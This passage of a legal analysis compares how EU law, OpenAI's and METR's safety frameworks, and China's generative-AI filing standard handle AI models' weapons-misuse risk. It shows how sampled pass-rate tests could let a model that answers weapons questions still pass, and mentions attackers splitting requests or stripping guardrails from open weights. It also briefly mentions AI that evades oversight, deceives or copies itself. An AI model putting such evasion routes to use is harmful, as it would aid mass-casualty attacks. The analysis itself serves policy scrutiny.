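4. They must adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

Most safeguards that developers now use would fit under one of these duties: biology tests under the first, refusal training and classifiers under the second, and the protection of model weights under the fourth. But Article 55 does not mention any of these safeguards, or weapons.

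Among the risks that need attention, recital 110 lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, "such as the ways in which barriers to entry can be lowered", including for the development and use of weapons (European Commission, *Recital 110*). It also lists offensive cyber capabilities, such as discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU statute. They explain its purpose and cannot create a duty by themselves, but courts use them to interpret unclear terms such as "systemic risk".

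The recital cautiously attributes its list to what "international approaches have so far identified", and it speaks of paying attention to the risks. An argument that this requires less than mitigating them would probably fail, because the recital also describes serious consequences for public health and safety as systemic risks, and a biological attack would have such consequences. In a press release that ASIS International quotes, the Commission gave lower barriers to chemical and biological weapons as an example of a systemic risk and said that the Act "mandates" assessment and mitigation. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), issued when enforcement began in August 2026, lists CBRN incidents first among such risks.

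The provider notifies the Commission early that a powerful model exists or soon will, but it does not need anyone to approve its work before release. Article 55 does not specify how far a provider must reduce a risk. "Mitigate" could mean a modest reduction or near-elimination, and most of the later disputes about the Code involve this ambiguity.

### Who is covered

The duties apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU, who checks that the provider has met its obligations and keeps the documents for ten years. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the rules, the representative must resign and tell the AI Office why. OpenAI names a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, as the provider of its systemic-risk models in the EU.

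Developers who publish their weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements, but they lose that exemption if the model poses systemic risk, and Article 55 has no exemption for them. Developers of such models must mitigate the risk of weapons misuse even though anyone who downloads the model can retrain it to stop refusing. Recital 110 mentions both release strategies and "the potential to remove guardrails" as factors in the risk, so a provider can hardly assume that an open model's refusals will survive when assessing it. The more durable options are to remove dangerous knowledge during training or to keep the weights private.

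Someone who removes the safeguards from an open model usually has no duty under Article 55. People who modify a model become providers in their own right only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Criminal law may apply to someone who does this to build a weapon, but generally at a later stage.

The Act exempts a provider that uses its own model for purely internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds the condition that the model must not pose systemic risk, so a company cannot claim the exemption for a model above the threshold that it uses in its European offices.

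A different exclusion may still help the company. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not cover models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A laboratory that is only testing an unreleased model is probably outside Article 55. But when engineers use the newest model every day to build the next one, it is hard to tell where testing stops and internal use begins. Once the company releases the model, it must also account for risks that stem from the model's "development", so the exclusion only postpones that part of the duty.

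OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers internal use narrowly. It applies to externally deployed models and, "in some cases", to internal ones, for the risk that a model evades oversight. It contains no general promise to assess CBRN risk for a model that only employees can use. An attack by an employee is perhaps less likely than one by any of millions of customers, but an employee would often face fewer safeguards.

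A provider that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 generally has until 2 August 2027 to bring it into compliance, according to Wilson Sonsini. In a July 2025 statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter named OpenAI's o3 among the most advanced models then on the EU market. That whole generation falls within the extension, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 came out too late for it. Since companies tend to withdraw old models, the extension should matter less each month, except for weights published before August 2025, which people can keep copying.

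### The Code's steps for CBRN risk

The Code's chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its third chapter, on safety and security, is only for providers of models with systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories recognise that they will often need to adopt "at least the state of the art", unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) shows how one developer has applied the chapter.

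**Safety framework.** A signatory first writes down how it will assess and mitigate systemic risks. The relevant measure, quoted in METR (2025), asks for a "high-level description" of current and planned processes and measures. OpenAI's framework covers four risks: cyber offence, CBRN, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines systemic risk to include a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. Those figures are not in the AI Act, but the definition must also serve for California's Senate Bill 53.

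Within CBRN, OpenAI concentrates on biological and chemical threats and tests biology first because the harm could be greatest. OpenAI says it does less about nuclear weapons because the necessary knowledge is extensive and classified, fissile material is hard to get, and nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. These reasons are sensible, but as a result the company's CBRN safeguards do not protect equally against all four kinds of weapon.

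OpenAI then sorts a model's capabilities into three CBRN tiers. A Tier 1 model has little advantage over a search engine, or gives experts minor help. A Tier 2 model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, by which OpenAI means people who have some elementary training in a relevant technical field, so that they can make a biological or chemical weapon of a known kind. A Tier 3 model either enables an expert to develop a new threat comparable to the agents that US health authorities rank as most dangerous, or can carry out the whole engineering or synthesis of a biological threat through connected equipment without a human.

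Like "marginal risk" in AI 800-1, the term "counterfactual" needs a baseline for comparison. OpenAI compares the model with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. This fixed baseline avoids a weakness of the American draft, where each new release raises the baseline for the next. Under OpenAI's definition, a model that helps a novice no more than its rivals do can still reach Tier 2, since none of those rivals existed in 2021.

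**Acceptance decision.** Under Commitment 4, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories commit to specifying criteria for acceptable risk and using them to decide whether to continue developing, selling or using the model. OpenAI begins with automated tests and sets in advance the scores that could indicate a new tier. The 80% mark on its biological-risk test, which GPT-Rosalind-6 exceeded, works similarly. A low score can help rule out a tier, while a high score leads to closer examination, perhaps by expert red teams or outside evaluators, after which the company makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

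OpenAI treats the best performance its testers get from a model as a lower bound, because users may later find better techniques. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. Reaching Tier 2 does not by itself block a release, but if the residual risk (the risk that remains after safeguards) is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further measures have lowered it enough. The framework gives no figure for an acceptable residual CBRN risk.

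Under Commitment 5, signatories apply safety measures throughout the model's life to keep its risks acceptable. Commitment 6 covers security. OpenAI describes its security measures fairly concretely. It encrypts unreleased weights, requires several people to approve access, logs that access and screens staff. It is vaguer about misuse. It matches safeguards to the model's capability and how it is released, and uses classifiers, human review and investigations to find out whether it needs more, but its framework does not specify which safeguards a Tier 2 model must have.

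A developer could be much more specific. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, a template for an imaginary company, attaches measures to its CBRN tier. The company filters hazardous chemical and biological data out of the training material to keep a model from reaching the tier. It protects the weights to the third of RAND's five security levels before developing a model that would reach it. Before release, it adds identity checks for advanced chemistry and biology, monitoring, refusal training, and input and output filters. METR also lists ways these measures could fail, such as an attacker splitting a task into harmless-looking questions for several models. The template follows the Code's third draft rather than the final version, so it shows what a framework can contain but doesn't establish what the Code requires.

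OpenAI records the results for each covered model in a Safety and Security Model Report and publishes details in its system cards. It also explains why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. This explanation may be the most useful part for an inspector, who can later check whether any of those conditions has occurred.

The company updates the report if something has seriously undermined its reasoning, such as further training, new tools connected to the model, or a serious incident. It also considers updating the report every six months for its most capable models, but does not need to update it if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code, or if a more capable model is due in less than a month. With releases as frequent as they were in 2026, the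 last exception could apply quite often.

**Incident reports.** OpenAI collects reports of possible incidents from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press. A team investigates and contains each incident. The company then works out whether any law requires it to report the incident, and by when. METR's template sets deadlines based on the incident's severity.

Incident reporting is probably the least helpful step against CBRN misuse. The Act defines a serious incident as one that has already caused harm, such as a death or serious damage to someone's health. If a user extracts a working recipe for a nerve agent but is caught before using it, the provider may therefore not have to report it under Article 55. Mass-casualty attacks are rare, so near misses like this would be the main source of warning. Providers can still report them voluntarily.

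### What a signature changes

Article 55 allows providers to "rely on" a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard appears. The Commission and the member states have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. Signatories can therefore organise their compliance around a known list of steps, and the AI Office knows what to check. Signatories can also expect more trust. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, providers that do not sign should prepare to receive more requests and supply more detail.

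But signing the Code does not prove compliance. A company can sign and then follow the Code badly, or meet its terms formally and still leave a dangerous gap. Meeting a harmonised standard would put the company in a stronger position, because a provider that does so is presumed to conform with the obligations the standard covers. The European standardisation organisations write these standards at the Commission's request.

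Suppose the AI Office doubts whether a developer tested its model properly for biological risk. If the developer had followed a harmonised standard on such tests, the Office would have to presume that the developer had complied, and show why it had not. A developer that followed the Code has a good argument, because the Commission has found the Code adequate. But the Office may still ask whether the tests satisfied Article 55, and the developer has to persuade it that they did.

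The Omnibus made this difference explicit. Codes of practice "have limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity", according to its recital 41 (Council of the European Union, 2026). The old Article 56 allowed the Commission to approve a code by a formal legal act and give it "general validity within the Union". The legislators removed that power because they considered it unnecessary for documents with so little legal effect. Now the Commission assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55, takes the opinion of the member states' AI Board into account, and publishes the result.

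The amendment left two drafting errors. Article 55 still refers to providers who do not adhere to an "approved" code, although the approval procedure has been removed. Recital 41 explains that providers may rely on codes "assessed as adequate", but it cites Article 54(2), which is about authorised representatives. The drafters evidently meant Article 55(2). A lawyer might try to exploit these errors, but the intention is clear enough that a court would probably not be persuaded.

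Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that the large developers held three different positions at the end of July 2026.

| Position | Developers | How they show compliance with Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and others | Through the Safety and Security chapter |
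| Signed the Safety and Security chapter only | xAI | Through the Safety and Security chapter |
| Signed nothing | Meta | By other adequate means, which the Commission assesses |

On weapons misuse, xAI (which Soares calls X) is in the same position as OpenAI, because it signed the chapter that contains everything in the Code about CBRN. Its refusal to sign the other two chapters affects how it shows compliance on transparency and copyright. Meta, which Christoph called the most prominent non-signatory in May, had still not signed at the end of July, three days before the Commission's enforcement powers began.

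### Whether a voluntary Code makes the safeguards voluntary

The duty in Article 55 is binding, although the Code's voluntary status could suggest that the EU does not require weapons-misuse safeguards at all. Article 55 does not mention weapons, classifiers or refusals. The risk criteria, the acceptance decision and the model report come from the Code, which the Commission, the Code's drafters and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, all call voluntary. Meta declined to sign the Code, and no law punishes it for that. In 2026 the legislators removed the procedure that could have given the Code general validity. The only text that explains what to do is therefore optional.

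Article 55 of the AI Act applies to "providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", including those that refuse to sign the voluntary code of practice. A duty can be binding even when the guidance on how to meet it is not. For example, an employer who must keep a workshop safe cannot ignore a broken ladder just because the official guidance on ladders is only advice.

The Act also expressly requires a provider that neither adheres to a code nor complies with a harmonised standard to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". This requirement would be pointless if the duty depended on signing. Meta therefore has the same legal duty as OpenAI. If it places a model above the threshold on the EU market, it has to test whether the model could help someone make a nerve agent and, if so, reduce the risk. It faces the same fines under Article 101 if it does not. It may use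 categories other than the Code's and present its evidence in another form, but it will probably have to explain more, since the AI Office cannot check its work against a familiar list.

The argument is right about individual measures, since no EU law obliges a developer to have three CBRN tiers or to install a classifier. A non-signatory might satisfy Article 55 by removing dangerous biology from its training data and producing good evidence from rigorous testing that the model cannot help a novice, even if it released the model with few other protections. The binding duty is to deal with the risk, and a provider needs a particular safeguard only when it has no other adequate way to do that.

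### Tiers that developers set for themselves

A more serious objection is that, although Article 55 is binding, neither it nor recital 110 sets a threshold for dangerous help with a weapon. Under the Code, signatories specify their own criteria for acceptable risk and then decide whether their models meet them. A developer under commercial pressure could set the decisive risk tier just above the abilities of its next model, and so follow its framework fully without changing anything it does.

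METR notes that the Code does not prescribe wording for risk tiers, which leaves developers much room to define their own. OpenAI's examples for Tier 1, where the model offers at most minor help, include step-by-step guidance "with specific parameters", which another company could reasonably consider a sign of Tier 2. In METR's template, the unacceptable tier begins when a model significantly raises a non-expert's chances of making or using a weapon that could kill more than 100 people, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at 50 deaths. METR leaves radiological weapons out of this tier because it expects them to kill few people. Developers can also revise their criteria. OpenAI submits material changes to its framework to two boards for oversight, but promises to publish them only within 30 days after the update.

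Developers set the tiers first, but the AI Office does not have to accept them. Article 55 obliges a provider to mitigate systemic risks, not just to follow its own framework. For example, a developer's only CBRN tier might begin when a model can build a weapon entirely by itself. The developer might then release, without safeguards, a model that cannot do that but can guide a beginner through growing a known pathogen. It would be no defence that the model was below the developer's tier, because the legal question is whether the developer has dealt with the risk. Signing the Code would be no defence either, because the Code gives no presumption of conformity.

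The AI Office can also act on such a judgement. It can evaluate the model itself if the documents it has requested are not enough, or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. Christoph explains that it may appoint experts from the panel and demand access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the provider to add safeguards and, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider may offer commitments to settle the matter, and the Commission can make them binding, so safeguards that a company chose itself could become a legal obligation.

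The Office can also compare developers with each other. OpenAI's Tiers 2 and 3, for example, nearly match the two thresholds in Anthropic's assessment of its Claude models, one for known weapons and one for novel ones. A provider with a far more permissive threshold would have to explain why, and if it had signed the Code, the Code's reference to the state of the art would make the threshold harder to justify.

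Comparing companies can expose an outlier, but it would not reveal a mistake that all the leading companies shared. They compete and read each other's frameworks, so their thresholds could rise together. To object, the Office would need its own view of how much help to a novice is too much. That takes expertise in weapons as well as in AI, and Soares reports that the Office's AI safety team has 38 people. The Office has said it prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues", according to Wilson Sonsini. Those talks may well lead a company to tighten its tiers, but outsiders will struggle to learn what the Office accepted and why.

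The duty is still binding despite this objection, but nobody outside the Commission and the companies can say exactly how much protection Article 55 requires. A published decision on one developer's CBRN tiers or a harmonised standard would make this clearer. Article 56 also allows the Commission to adopt binding common rules if the AI Office finds a code inadequate, but that paragraph is tied to an August 2025 deadline, and lawyers could disagree about whether the power survives it. A threshold fixed in any of these ways would leave developers less choice. It would also need revising as models and tests improve, as the Commission is already finding with the 10^25 threshold.

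## Filing before public release in China

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public in China normally has to test it, submit a safety report and wait for the regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), to accept the filing. This is stricter on timing than the EU rule, since developers there can release a model without approval. How much the filing protects against weapons misuse depends on what the company has to test for, and most of that detail is in a national standard that is formally only recommended.

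### From the Interim Measures to a national standard

The duty comes from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The CAC and six other departments issued them in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. They are departmental rules, which rank below a statute but bind the companies they cover.

Article 17 requires providers to carry out a safety assessment and file their algorithms if their services have "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". This roughly means that a service could influence what many people think or lead them to act together. An earlier draft required an assessment for every generative AI service offered to the public, according to the Library of Congress (2023). The final wording is narrower but probably exempts few general chatbots, since most will discuss politics or the news with anyone who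 asks.

The Measures do not explain how to carry out the assessment. TC260 did so in a technical document, TC260-003, issued on 29 February 2024 and translated in CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A technical document ranks below even a recommended national standard, but Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* points out that this was the only official text with any detail on the assessment, and that regulators could use it to judge companies' submissions. Geopolitechs counts it among the provisional texts that Chinese companies widely follow because the regulator supports them.

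TC260 then turned the document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which appeared on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November. According to its introduction, the standard supports filing, registration, testing and evaluation. The authorities did not make it mandatory, although they did make GB 45438-2025, a standard for labelling AI-generated content, mandatory the same year. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China* lists both standards.

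The standard still has practical force because the applicant needs a favourable decision. A company could try to prove that its service is safe in some other way, and TC260-003 expressly allowed this if the company showed that its own measures had the same effect. But it would have to persuade an official who already has a list of tests, while its competitors use that list and launch. CMS observes that recommended standards commonly guide companies' compliance. But in a note to its translation of the final standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), CSET says it is unclear how far anyone can enforce the stricter measures in such a competitive industry.

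### Algorithm filing, service filing and registration

Chinese companies deal with three procedures that English reports often call by the same name. Guangzhou's guide for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, distinguishes algorithm filing, service filing (also called large-model filing) and registration. Algorithm filing is the oldest. It began with the March 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, and rules on synthetic text, voices and images extended it in January 2023, as the law firm Han Kun explains in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026).

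| Procedure | What it covers | Who handles it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm filing | Algorithms that recommend or generate content and can shape opinion | The CAC's online filing system | Within ten working days after the service starts |
| Service filing | A public service that runs on the provider's own or retrained model | The provincial office, then the national CAC | In practice, before public release |
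| Registration | An application that directly calls a model already on file | The local CAC office | In practice, before public release |

For algorithm filing, the company submits descriptions of its service and its algorithm, a self-assessment and a text for publication. It may file after launch, so the procedure gives the state a record but doesn't prevent a release.

Article 17 of the Interim Measures refers to this older procedure, so its wording does not clearly require approval before release. That requirement comes more from how the CAC runs service filing, but companies still treat it as a real one. Apple obtained approval to offer its AI features on iPhones in China in July 2026 and completed the step for tablets and laptops in November, with the public release planned for December, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator for use on tablets*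 (2026). It had also trained a model for the Chinese market with Alibaba's support.

Companies had completed 1,245 service filings and 955 registrations by 31 October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 for the end of 2025. Filings therefore grew by about two thirds in ten months, and registrations more than doubled.

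The growth of registration matters for weapons misuse because a registered application relies largely on the safeguards of its underlying model. The application's developer can still change what users get out of that model, for instance by connecting it to a search tool that finds technical papers. The lighter registration procedure makes sense for a shop that adds a filed chatbot to its website, but less so for an application that gives the same model new abilities.

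### One application, from test questions to decision

A Chinese company that retrains an open model and offers it as a public chatbot needs a service filing, because registration is only for applications that use a filed model directly (Sabio, 2026, *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*). TC260-003 would also have required the original model to be on file. The draft national standard dropped this condition (Geopolitechs, 2024, *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?*), and the final version does not restore it. The company may therefore start from a foreign model that no Chinese authority has examined.

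The company begins with the training data. Before collecting from a website or dataset, it samples the content, and it must not collect from that source if more than 5% is "illegal and unhealthy", the standard's term for content that carries any of 29 listed risks. After collection, the company samples again, applies the same limit, and then filters everything that remains.

Next the company writes test questions. The main bank needs at least 2,000, and they must cover 31 risks: the 29 that apply to data, plus inaccurate and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Two smaller banks of at least 500 questions each test refusals. One contains questions the model should refuse, and the other contains questions it should answer on subjects such as China's political system, history and customs, so that a company cannot pass by making its model refuse anything sensitive. The company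 should update the main bank and the bank of questions to refuse at least once a month, but the standard sets no such interval for the questions the model should answer.

Appendix B of the standard describes how to run the tests and what counts as a pass.

| What the company measures | Smallest sample | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal or unhealthy content in one data source | Not specified | No more than 5% |
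| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% clean |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | At least 98% clean |
| Answers to the main question bank, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
| Answers to the main question bank, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
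| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The 90% figure applies to the model's output before any other program processes it, so an external classifier that blocks bad answers before they reach the user does not improve the score. This partly explains why the limit looks so low, since the company can add filters afterwards and the standard separately requires it to check what users type in.

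The company then writes its report. Under TC260-003, it marks each provision as met, not met or not applicable, and attaches evidence. An unmet provision does not automatically end the application, but the company has to give the reasons and describe how it will comply. If it carried out the assessment itself, three people must sign: its legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment and the person responsible for the legal part. The signatures make the head of the company share responsibility for the results, which discourages engineers from inventing them. GB/T 45654-2025 has no equivalent rules, so the report's form now depends on what the filing authorities ask for.

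The provincial office receives the application and passes it to the national CAC. Officials can run the same tests as the company, since the standard is also meant for regulators and outside evaluators. Companies in Beijing had filed 216 models by February 2026, and the average filing time had fallen to two months since the city began advising applicants individually, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). If the CAC accepts the filing, it publishes the service's number, and the company must display the model's name and number in the product. The CAC's notices list only completed filings, so outsiders cannot tell whether an answer about weapons has ever held up an application.

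After release, the company must monitor the service and suspend users who keep entering illegal or unhealthy requests. TC260-003 set the limit at three such requests in a row or five in a day, while the final standard lets each company choose and publish its own limit. The company must also repeat its safety assessment internally after important updates. Only one of more than a thousand services changed its filing details in September and October 2026, although developers update models constantly, so most updates probably never go to the CAC for a new decision.

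### What a 90% pass rate reveals

A pass rate of 90% is useful evidence about common faults. A model that gives bad answers to 15% of the questions will give about 150 in a sample of 1,000 and will almost certainly fail, while a model with a true rate of 5% will almost certainly pass. This is a reasonable way to measure progress on insults or copied song lyrics, because ten such answers do roughly ten times the harm of one.

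A model could pass this test even if it gave complete and correct instructions for making a nerve agent. If one of the 2,000 questions in the bank asks for them, there is an even chance that it will not be among the 1,000 the company draws at random. If it is drawn, the answer counts as one failure, and the standard allows a hundred. A model that made no other mistake would score 99.9%. If the sample had twenty weapons questions and the model answered all of them in full, but made no other mistake, it would score 98% and still pass.

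The refusal test is stricter, but a model can still pass it while answering every weapons question it is asked. If 20 of the 500 questions the model should refuse concern weapons, a random sample of 300 will contain about twelve of them. A model that answers all twelve and refuses the rest has a refusal rate of 96%, above the 95% minimum.

Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a model gives seriously dangerous help on one in 10,000 prompts, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no such case. A service that handles a million similar prompts a day would give that help about 100 times. Attackers make the problem worse by rephrasing refused requests or dividing them into harmless-looking parts, and Appendix B does not require testers to do the same.

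Raising the threshold to 99% would not fix this, because every failure would still count equally. A test for mass-casualty weapons would need its own category, which the Chinese standard lacks. In that category, experts would judge how serious each answer is, and a single serious answer would be enough to fail.

### Weapons in the risk list and the tests

Appendix A sorts the 31 risks into five groups: eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations, seven violations of other people's rights, and two failures of accuracy or reliability in sensitive services. None of the entries mentions malicious code or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though a few could still apply indirectly to an answer about weapons.

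| Entry in Appendix A | When it could cover help with a weapon | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Endangering national security and national interest | The user plans an attack on the state or its infrastructure | A laboratory protocol names no target |
| Promotion of terrorism or extremism | The answer encourages or praises an attack | Technical instructions need not promote anything |
| Promotion of violence, obscenity or pornography | The answer encourages people to use the weapon | The same |
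| Other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations | Another law forbids giving the information | The tester has to know and apply that law |
| Endangerment of the physical or mental health of another | The answer helps to poison or infect someone | The refusal tests need not cover this entry |

The entry on prohibited content is probably the best of these routes. China's Criminal Law punishes people who teach others how to commit crimes or supply tools for breaking into computer systems. A tester could reasonably conclude that the law prohibits a recipe for a nerve agent or a working program for attacking a power station. But a catch-all entry does not prompt the company to test for either, and it could fill the fifty questions it needs under this heading with questions about gambling and drugs.

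The tests in Appendix B do not require a company to check for weapons misuse either. The keyword library must contain at least 10,000 terms and cover the first two groups of risks, but none of those terms has to concern pathogens, toxins or exploits. In the main question bank, the minimum numbers for the 31 risks add up to 1,130 questions, which leaves a company at least 870 more to distribute as it likes. It could devote all or none of these to biology and hacking.

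Several computer security provisions require the company to audit its software for vulnerabilities, look for backdoors in the model and monitor inputs for injection attacks. These measures protect the service from hackers but do not stop it from helping a hacker attack somebody else.

Appendix B also has no equivalent of the capability tests that AI 800-1 recommends. The data rules have a similar gap, because an ordinary virology paper is neither illegal nor unhealthy. A company can train on thousands of such papers without coming near the 5% limit.

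One provision may even discourage caution. A model must refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously try to elicit illegal and unhealthy information, and it must answer all others. Read literally, this requires the model to help someone who wants to grow a dangerous pathogen but writes like a graduate student, because the question is not obviously extreme. Regulators are unlikely to insist on that reading for an openly dangerous request, but a developer who blocks most biology questions as a precaution, as Anthropic has done with its Claude Fable models, would depart from the text.

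### The sentence on weapons from February 2024

The fourth chapter of TC260-003 contains the clearest statement on weapons in any of the texts behind the filing procedure. It states that providers "shall pay close attention" to the long-term risks of generative AI. They should be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and should focus on risks such as its use to write malware or to create biological or chemical weapons. The passage does not mention nuclear or radiological weapons.

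The instruction in Chapter 4 to "pay close attention" had little effect on the assessment, however. The assessment covered only Chapters 5 to 8, so a company did not have to report what it had done about Chapter 4. The instruction is also hard to breach, because a company can pay close attention to a risk and leave the model unchanged. TC260 made the list of 31 risks a normative part of the document, meaning that the document's requirements depended on the list, but the list did not include weapons or malware.

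GB/T 45654-2025 does not contain the sentence. It also downgrades the risk list to an appendix "for reference". The downgrade may matter less than it seems, because the main text still requires a 90% pass rate and a note there defines a pass in terms of the 31 risks.

TC260 may have dropped the sentence because it had covered the subject elsewhere. The first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which discusses weapons at some length, appeared between the technical document and the final standard. It would make sense to cover weapons in the framework, which deals with risks broadly, and limit the standard to content. But the discussion of weapons also moved from a document that companies used for filing to one they don't have to follow.

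### Whether filing makes weapons safeguards compulsory

The case for the view that Chinese law already requires weapons-misuse safeguards can be put in four steps.

1. A provider must complete a safety assessment and a filing before it offers the public a generative AI service that can shape opinion.
2. The authorities judge the assessment by GB/T 45654-2025, so companies have to follow the standard although it is formally recommended.
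3. The standard's list of risks includes help with CBRN weapons and destructive cyberattacks.
4. A model that gives such help fails the assessment.

If all four were true, no such model could lawfully reach the Chinese public, and developers would need safeguards strong enough to prevent that.

Article 17 imposes the duty to assess and file. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* reports that the CAC's campaigns against AI misuse have targeted unfiled models. Companies also largely have to follow the standard, though as a matter of administrative practice. A company with good lawyers and another way of proving safety might succeed in filing without following it, but few would choose to try.

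The claim about the risk list is much weaker, because Appendix A covers weapons only when an answer also fits a heading such as terrorism, national security or prohibited content. Defenders of the claim can fairly reply that a mass-casualty weapon endangers national security by its nature, and that no Chinese official would accept a chatbot that explains how to build one. The CAC has wide discretion, and an examiner who receives a recipe for sarin during a test can surely find a heading for it.

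But the reply depends on the examiner asking the question, and the standard is mainly about other content. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology*, in its note on the May 2024 draft, describes the text as primarily a means of preventing content that the Communist Party finds objectionable. Geopolitechs saw a focus on "content safety (or ideological security)" in TC260-003. Politics and discrimination account for 850 of the 1,130 questions that the standard allots to particular risks, so an examiner who follows the list will spend most of the time on them.

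Even if every weapons question counted under some heading on the list, meeting the standard would not show that a model has a safeguard against mass-casualty weapons. Such a safeguard has to prevent particular answers, but the standard only requires the share of bad answers to be small. A model could answer twenty weapons questions and still pass with 98%.

Chinese law therefore requires a safety assessment that strongly emphasizes content. This indirectly helps guard against weapons misuse, because a company that has built refusal training, input filters and a monitoring team for political content can also apply them to requests about nerve agents. The officials who handle its application decide whether it must. A published rejection of an application over weapons safeguards, or an official question bank that included weapons, would make the case for a real duty much stronger.

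### Services and models outside the procedure

The Interim Measures cover services that generate content for the public in mainland China. They do not cover research and development, or a company's internal use of AI if the public receives no service. According to Sabio, a system used only by employees generally needs no filing. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a model that has dangerous biological knowledge, test it and let its staff use it for months without a service filing. If the laboratory then decides against a public release, the CAC may never see an assessment.

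Offering a model through a programming interface does not exempt a company from the rules, because the Measures count such companies as providers. It is less clear whether the rules cover a tool sold only to pharmaceutical companies. Its customers are not the general public, and software that designs molecules has little influence on public opinion, but such a tool might be more useful to a weapons maker than any chatbot.

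The Measures are even harder to apply to published weights, because they regulate services and a developer who puts a model online for download does not necessarily run one. Anyone who then builds a public chatbot on the model in China has to file, but someone who downloads it to make a weapon does not, because they offer no service. A developer that serves only foreign customers also seems to fall outside the Measures, however capable its model is.

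Unlike the EU's rules on systemic risk, China's filing procedure has no computing-power threshold. It received 133 new services in two months, presumably including many modest ones. A small company may have to file a travel chatbot, while a research institute does not have to file a far more powerful model that it keeps from the public. Basing the requirement on public access makes sense for controlling what people read, but a model's capability would be a better criterion for guarding against weapons misuse.

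Separate trial measures on AI ethics do cover research. CMS lists the activities that call for particular caution, including models able to mobilise the public and highly autonomous systems used where safety is at risk. Help with weapons is not among the examples, but an ethics committee could consider it under the general concern for human health and public order.

### Binding changes in 2026

China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, adding the law's first article on AI, which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Mondaq, the article supports the development of AI and stresses ethics and the monitoring and assessment of risks. CMS describes it as a "legislative orientation" towards balancing development and security. The article commits the state to these aims but does not itself require developers to run tests or install safeguards. It does give ministries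 a statute to cite when they write stricter rules on AI risk, including rules on weapons.

The law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) notes that new measures on human-like interaction, which cover services such as AI companions, took effect in July 2026. The filings that the CAC announced for September and October included one such service. The measures bring more kinds of service under specific rules, but they address the risks of emotional attachment to a machine, not weapons misuse.

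The CAC has also begun to list services that run on the phone itself, with seven in July and three more in the autumn. These matter more for misuse because a model on a phone can answer without connecting to the provider. GB/T 45654-2025 requires an on-device safety module that checks answers against keywords and keeps logs, and the provider must update it whenever the phone is online. A user who stays offline keeps the old safeguards, along with any weaknesses the provider has since fixed.

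None of these changes adds weapons to the risks that an applicant must test for. A general AI law could do so. In 2023 the State Council announced preparations for a draft, but according to CMS no official text had appeared by December 2025. Merits & Tree reports that in July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's planning agency, called for faster work on such a law.

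## Developers' promises and when American law enforces them

Developers in the United States don't need permission to release a model, and no federal statute requires them to guard it against weapons misuse. They adopted such safeguards largely on their own initiative and described them in public promises, which take three legal forms.

A pledge states an intention, often in a document that several companies sign together, and nobody can sue or fine a company merely for breaking it. A voluntary plan is a safety framework that a company publishes and follows by choice. It usually contains more detail than a pledge, but the company may rewrite it at any time. A statutory plan can have the same wording as a voluntary one, but a statute requires the company to publish and follow it. California, New York and Illinois have passed such statutes.

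### The White House accord

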